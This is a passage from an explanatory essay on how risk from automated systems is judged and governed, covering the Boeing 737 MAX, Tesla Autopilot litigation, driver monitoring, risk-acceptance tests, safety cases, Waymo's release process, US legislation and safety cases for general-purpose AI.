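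Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the design and the documents. MCAS now uses both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft. A separate monitor can shut down false stabiliser commands. Boeing also made the disagreement alert standard, revised or added eight emergency procedures, and proposed more training. Pilots now know about MCAS but no longer have to be its main safeguard. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system.

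### Tesla's names and the Benavides verdict

Tesla disclosed the main limit of its driver assistance. Its manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", as IIHS pointed out in 2019. California objected to the company's marketing, which gave a different impression.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly. An administrative law judge had proposed suspending the company's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or face the dealer suspension.

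Tesla dropped the term from its marketing in California and avoided both suspensions, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to make clear that a driver must supervise. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names for years. Slow enforcement may be unfair to a company, but it doesn't make a misleading name accurate. Only the marketing changed, so drivers who had already learned to overtrust the system still had the same cars.

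The Benavides case concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

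In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyer had argued that the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people. Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, partly because the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system. The judge refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

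Tesla has appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to fit non-standard safety features, so the appeal may affect whether a manufacturer can rely on warnings when a stronger safeguard exists.

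### Who is responsible after a warning?

Giving users a clear warning respects their ability to choose. A driver with back pain may reasonably want steering assistance on a long trip, and she would lose it if manufacturers removed every feature that a careless person could misuse. On this view, a driver who knows he must watch the road but looks for his phone instead is responsible for the result.

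But a warning can also move blame to someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the automation disconnected.

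Elish's idea fits the Lion Air pilots closely, because they had to counter MCAS repeatedly although their manual did not mention it. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots flew after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, but the design still relied on them to overcome its errors. The idea fits McGee less well, since he could have kept his eyes on the road. However, Tesla could foresee that some drivers would look away, and it could have made this less likely. The jury left most of the blame with the driver, which is compatible with both points.

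Benavides and Angulo had not bought the car, read its manual or agreed to the risk, so neither side of this argument helps them much. A pedestrian usually can't tell whether an approaching car is steering itself, what its software can't detect or whether the driver is paying attention. Even if she knew, she might not have time to move, so a warning in the manual protects her only if it changes what the driver does.

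### Limits that the system enforces

Geofencing enforces a system's limits whether or not the driver remembers them. The software compares the car's position with a map and prevents the system from switching on outside the permitted roads. The version of Super Cruise that Singer and Jenness used worked only on mapped, divided, limited-access highways, so it would not have been available at an ordinary intersection like the one in Key Largo. McGee might still have dropped his phone, but he would have been steering by hand and perhaps less willing to reach for it.

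Driver monitoring enforces attention rather than limits on where the system can be used. Super Cruise uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking ahead. If he looks away for several seconds, a light on the steering wheel flashes green. If he still doesn't look back, it flashes red, the car beeps or vibrates the seat, and he has to take over. About ten seconds later, a recorded voice tells him to take control, and the system locks him out for the rest of the trip. If he still doesn't respond, the car stops with its hazard lights on and contacts emergency services.

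These measures protect pedestrians as well as the driver, whether or not he has read the manual. They don't necessarily correct his beliefs. Super Cruise had both measures, yet more than half of its regular users were still comfortable treating it as self-driving. A camera can detect where a driver is looking, but not whether he is thinking about the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) concludes that escalating reminders are effective at changing behaviour but do not ensure more attentive driving.

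Surveys suggest that customers may accept such restrictions more readily than manufacturers might fear. In the 2022 survey, IIHS found that the vast majority of drivers who had received attention reminders considered them helpful, though some found them annoying. Most respondents also thought lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose. *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (2025), a survey, likewise found that drivers who knew about monitoring were more willing to accept it. The same drivers tended to overestimate how automated their own cars were, which is a good reason not to leave the limits to their judgement.

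A geofence enforces only the limits on its map, so the car has to detect fog or a newly closed lane in some other way. In a driverless taxi, the operator's software enforces all the limits, so the passenger doesn't have to remember any, but no driver is there to notice a limit the software misses.

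## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and on what grounds?

Even a taxi that enforces all its own limits will occasionally hurt someone, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for it to carry passengers. The answer depends on the evidence, but also on the test the decision-maker applies. Engineers and lawmakers mostly use four:

- The risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The idea comes from British law, where the Court of Appeal applied it in 1949 to the death of a coal miner in a collapse underground.
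- The system must be safer than an average human driver. Engineers call this a positive risk balance.
- It must be as safe as a careful and competent driver, which leaves drunk, exhausted and distracted people out of the comparison.
- It must be free of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 ties "unreasonable" to what society considers morally unacceptable in the given context.

### Half the deaths, but different victims

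Suppose human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, 70 in vehicles and 30 on foot. A driverless system then takes over all the driving, and the total falls to 50, of whom 15 are in vehicles and 35 on foot. Ten of the pedestrians die in a way that hardly ever happened before, because the software mistakes a person crouching at the kerb for a bag and drives on. (All these figures are invented.)

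The system passes when compared with average drivers, since 50 is fewer than 100. But it has made walking more dangerous, so it would fail if the assessor compared each group separately. The result also depends on the human benchmark. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines the positive risk balance by comparison with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle, which is a stricter benchmark than the average vehicle because many cars on the road are old. It also describes a French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, under which a new system must do at least as well overall as existing ones. In a city that already had robotaxis, a new system might then have to match both them and human drivers.

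Suppose that 60 of the original 100 deaths involved drivers who were drunk, speeding, exhausted or on the phone. Careful drivers might then have caused about 40 deaths, so the system, which causes 50, fails the careful-driver test. It would arguably fail even if it caused only 30, because any careful driver would have noticed the people at the kerb.

Under ALARP, whether the system passes depends on the price of a remedy. Suppose an extra sensor would prevent eight of the ten new deaths, and the region values preventing a death at $10 million, so the benefit is $80 million a year. If the sensor costs $100 million a year, the system fails without it, because $100 million is not grossly more than $80 million. If the sensor costs $2 billion, the system passes without it, with the same 50 deaths. Even a very dangerous machine could therefore pass if nobody knew an affordable fix. To prevent this,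 British regulators set an upper limit, a one in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public, above which they will not normally accept cost as a reason to leave a risk in place.

There is no fixed calculation for "absence of unreasonable risk", but American practice suggests that a low injury rate is not enough to meet the standard. Waymo's taxis had a low injury rate, but the company still had to recall them over incidents involving closed lanes.

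Whoever chooses the test therefore makes a large part of the decision. ISO 21448 lists several possible grounds for accepting a risk, and according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), each of them needs a benchmark. A company that chose both the test and the benchmark after seeing its results could probably find a combination that let it pass. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper from Waymo, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no need to choose between overall statistics and conduct in single events, and they use both. This is sensible, but in the example the two support opposite conclusions, and someone still has to decide which matters more.

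### A small safety case for rain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the operator of a driverless taxi wants to claim that it is acceptably safe to carry passengers in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, on mapped city streets, at up to 40 miles an hour. The engineers might support this with four smaller claims:

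| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sees pedestrians in time to stop | 300 track runs in artificial rain without a miss, so a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence | Artificial rain affects the sensors as real rain does | The sprinklers make larger drops, which scatter less laser light |
| It can pull over safely after losing a sensor | Engineers cut off the lidar in 200 wet runs, and the taxi pulled over safely each time | Rain doesn't degrade all the sensors at once | Spray from a truck blinds the lidar and the cameras together |
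| It can stop on wet roads | Braking tests on wet asphalt | Streets grip about as well as the test track | Wet steel plates at roadworks are more slippery |
| It stays out of heavier rain | In trials, the software ended or refused every trip above the limit | The weather service reports heavy rain in time | A cloudburst begins halfway through a trip |

The table combines test results, redundancy and a known limit. None of these alone would justify carrying passengers in the rain. For example, the 200 runs without lidar are useful only if the cameras and radar can detect pedestrians in rain.

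Safety engineers call such objections defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, reasons to doubt it. If the taxi hit a dummy in real rain, that would rebut the first claim. The sprinkler objection only undercuts it. The taxi may still see well in real rain, but the 300 runs no longer show that it does.

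The engineers might respond to an objection by repeating some of the runs in natural rain, or by making the taxi drop back from trucks on wet roads so that the spray no longer reaches it. But they can't prevent cloudbursts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how an objection that nobody can defeat may become a "residual doubt", a risk that someone has to accept before the system goes into use. Recording the risk from cloudbursts as a residual doubt at least makes clear who accepted it, and it gives the operator a limitation to disclose.

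A reviewer should also ask whether the four claims together are enough. They aren't, because none covers standing water on the road. The Waymo taxi that drove into a flooded section of road in April 2026 had detected the water and slowed down, so the engineers would have to show both that the taxi detects floods and that it responds to them correctly.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's twelve criteria

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless product has to cover. Its main author was Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon researcher. The standard lists a very large number of topics, from sensor faults to vehicle maintenance, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. People independent of the developers then assess the case. The standard prescribes no particular road test and no maximum death rate, so assessors can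 use it to find a hazard the developer overlooked, such as road spray, but not to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Its use is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Waymo outlined its own safety case in a 2023 paper by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, in *Building a credible case for safety*. The 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues adds the twelve criteria that it applies to each new release. Several concern how the taxi drives, such as its predicted collision rate, its compliance with traffic rules and how often it gets stranded. Others concern the developers' work, including hazard analysis, cybersecurity and the handling of known bugs. Three groups of people take part in the decision:

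1. Each method has an owner, who recommends a target and later reports how the release performed.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and then decides on the release. It also decides how many miles the fleet may drive, how to divide them between cities and how quickly to introduce the software.

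The board can use these limits to reduce the risk. If two cities both allow driving in rain but one gets more rain, or less predictable rain, the board can give that city fewer miles.

Setting the targets in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result. But failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a release, because the board weighs all twelve together and its judgement is partly qualitative. Favarò and colleagues add that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

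Waymo (2025) claims that no autonomous vehicle company had previously published this much about its safety process. Outsiders can use the list of criteria to check whether Waymo considers the right topics, but the paper omits the numerical targets. The criterion on traffic rules includes success rates per encounter, which outsiders would need to judge the school-bus and closed-lane failures. Without the targets and results, they cannot tell whether the software missed a strict target or met a lax one. The safety case's independent reviewers also work at Waymo.

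### Do safety cases mainly persuade their authors?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases, which she discusses in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. Engineers who have to argue that a taxi is safe in rain will look for evidence that it is, and may treat 300 successful runs as sufficient proof. She has also suggested that regulators who read such arguments start to think like the applicant.

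Her critique resembles the findings of the official review of a British military accident. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the aircraft's safety case missed the main dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites his phrase "culture of paper safety" for organisations that spend their time on elaborate arguments instead of making the system safer.

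Supporters of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

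In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the bias doesn't ruin civil aviation, where the FAA authorises engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, to approve designs on its behalf. The FAA certified the 737 MAX three years later, and the House committee found the agency's oversight grossly insufficient, which weakens his point. But aviation's overall record supports him and suggests that the bias is manageable when many people check a design and investigators examine every serious accident.

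*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that developers search systematically for defeaters and record them in the safety case, as they already log hazards. It also describes the countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion. For the taxi, a second team would make the strongest case it could that the taxi is not acceptably safe in rain. That team would have a reason to drive behind trucks and look for steel plates, which the first team lacks. Competent outside reviewers can do the same work, but they usually see the case only occasionally and near the end.

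This is a good answer to the bias, though it works only if the people who search for objections can delay a launch. A countercase that the company files and ignores is also paper safety. A countercase also can't include an objection that nobody thinks of.

### Who gives permission?

| System | Before use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The aviation authority approves the design | It can order changes or ground the aircraft |
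| Car in the US | The manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards | NHTSA can require a recall |
| Driverless vehicle in the EU | A national authority approves the type under EU rules | It can withdraw the approval |
| Self-driving vehicle in Great Britain | The government authorises it under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| Drone in the EU | Nobody, the aviation authority, or both authority and certifier, depending on the risk | The authority can stop the operation |

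The American system for cars is the quickest for manufacturers, but its federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives. A company can therefore truthfully certify a driverless car without showing the federal government that the car recognises a closed lane. States fill part of the gap with permits, which they can restrict, as California did with its freeway ban. The aviation system requires far more checking before use, though manufacturers' own employees do much of it on the authority's behalf.

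Under the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, which at first covered only small series, the manufacturer defines what residual risk is acceptable. The rules give an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about a third of the current American road death rate. Member states still control where the vehicles may operate.

Britain's Act is the clearest example of the careful-driver test. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The system in the earlier example would meet the second aim but not the first. The government plans to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

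European drone rules require more checking for more dangerous flights. A small drone that stays in sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds needs no individual approval. For riskier flights, such as deliveries beyond the pilot's view, the operator has to assess the risk based on the drone's size and speed, the people below and other air traffic, and then ask the authority for permission. Drones that carry passengers need certification, much as airliners do. A similar scheme for autonomous ground vehicles might require less evidence for a delivery robot at walking pace than for a car on a freeway.

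### What the US Congress has proposed

Two American bills would make safety cases a federal requirement. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), as introduced in February, covers automated vehicles in general. The manufacturer would have to support its conclusion that the system presents no unreasonable risk, and the safety case would have to describe the system's redundancies, its operational design domain and the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used. The bill would also make companies report their mileage every quarter for five years, which NHTSA has declined to require.

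The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, covers commercial vehicles such as driverless trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the bill would require a safety case showing that a truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. The two bills therefore use different tests. A truck that halved deaths but failed to detect crouching people might pass the truck bill's test and fail the other bill's.

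Manufacturers would certify themselves under both a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, according to Smart Cities Dive, and the truck bill, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. NHTSA could ask to see a safety case under the SELF DRIVE Act but would not have to approve it before sales began. This would improve on the present system because manufacturers would have to write down their safety argument. However, confirmation bias is most dangerous when no outsider has to agree with the argument.

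The SELF DRIVE Act would also stop states from prohibiting the sale of a system that has a safety case. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that it had "grave concerns" about such a broad federal role (Brooks (2026)). How much authority states would lose depends largely on whether they could still restrict vehicles already in use, which the draft seemed to allow in some form.

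A House subcommittee forwarded the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to Congress Docket (2026), and the full committee had not reached agreement by June. The truck bill passed its committee by 62 to 2 in May. But The Trucker's *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers*, from a September/October magazine, treats the Senate's version as still to come, and Aued (2026), in *Tuesday’s Headlines Do the Robot*, was still calling for federal rules on 20 October.

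NHTSA is working on another approach. It wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. A test can offer that certainty, whereas two competent reviewers may disagree about a safety case. But a test covers only the situations its designers chose, so tests and safety cases would work better together.

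### Decisions that stay open after launch

Initial approval rests mostly on predictions, and regulators and companies can limit the damage from a wrong one by expanding in stages. Waymo's mileage limits are one example. The SELF DRIVE Act would also let the government cap the fleet size and revenue of companies that carry paying customers during testing (FreightWaves, *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*, 2026). A revised bill in Washington, DC would allow robotaxis by 2028, with at most 800 citywide (FOX 5 DC, *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, 2026) and 200 per operator (Rogers, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, 2026).

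A cap only gives the operator more time, so someone also has to measure whether the predictions were right. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the case assumes that the taxi wrongly enters no more than one closed lane in 1,000, the operator has to count the closed lanes the taxi encounters and the ones it enters. The operator can also decide in advance at what count it will stop the service.

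Suppose the operator will withdraw the taxis from freeways after a certain number of wrong entries in the first 500 closures:

| Withdraw after | Chance of withdrawing a good system (1 in 1,000) | Chance of withdrawing a bad one (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 entry | 39% | 99% |
| 3 entries | 1.4% | 88% |

The choice between the two thresholds should depend on the harm a single wrong entry could do. The stricter one often stops a service that was working as promised, while the looser one misses one bad system in eight and allows two wrong entries before anyone acts. If road crews are working behind the cones, the operator should probably accept the stricter threshold's false alarms.

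A company that has just opened a profitable service will be tempted to explain away each incident as a special case unless it has already set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk. It can also easily change a threshold that nobody else knows. Regulators could require companies to file their thresholds before launch, even if some details stay confidential.

Courts can also judge whether the risk was acceptable. Under the SELF DRIVE Act as introduced, a safety case would not exempt a company from common-law liability. The truck bill would give the manufacturer of a fully driverless truck the duties of the driver, but FreightWaves points out that it leaves courts to decide who pays. In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable safer alternative existed. A family whose relative died crouching at the kerb could therefore argue that an affordable sensor would have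 saved him, and the company's good average safety record would be a weak defence. A developer that passed the average-driver test before launch may then face a standard in court close to ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

### Launch now or wait?

The case for early deployment is that people keep dying in crashes while developers improve the system. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, the earlier launch saved more lives.

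Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars could take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. A system that is ready now and 20% safer than human drivers would save 800 lives a year. A version that is 80% safer would save 3,200 a year but won't be ready for five years. Launching now would save 4,000 lives over those five years, provided the better version still arrives on time.

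The argument can fail because that condition may not hold. If the early version kills pedestrians in a strange and avoidable way, the public may turn against the technology. A backlash that delayed the better version by two years would lead to 6,400 additional deaths, more than the early launch prevented. A 15-month delay would be enough to cancel out the lives saved. Cruise lost its permits after one badly handled crash, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis 14 months later. The developers also can't be sure before launch that their first version is 20% safer. If it is 20% more dangerous, launching it would cause 800 additional deaths a year.

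Others object to accepting some deaths in order to prevent more. The people the system saves are mostly in vehicles, while some of the people it kills are pedestrians who never agreed to the risk and would have lived if humans had kept driving. Comparing total deaths leaves this out. But if deployment is delayed, drunk drivers will hit people who didn't agree to that risk either.

Waymo's record supports early deployment, at least for a company that prepares as carefully. If Waymo had waited for near-perfect software, it would have prevented none of the roughly 55 serious crashes that its taxis seem to have avoided. Waiting for a specific repair, for example by keeping the taxis off freeways for a few months, gives up only a small part of that benefit. The case for delay is therefore usually strongest when it applies to one activity rather than the whole service.

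### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have also begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that these mostly argue at the point of release that testers found no dangerous behaviour. In aviation, by comparison, an engine is safe because of decisions throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests, and the paper warns that AI companies could end up with safety that exists only on paper. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the difficulty to the technology. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, often have no agreed correct answer to test against, and may build on another company's model that changes without notice. Engineers can specify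 the streets, speed and rainfall for a driverless taxi, but a general-purpose model has no comparable operational design domain. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that keep learning after release and may therefore act against human values in ways that nobody predicted. It would accept the residual risk only if the risk is limited and justified and people can revise their assessment of it later. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because an assessment from before release can soon be out of date when the robot keeps changing.
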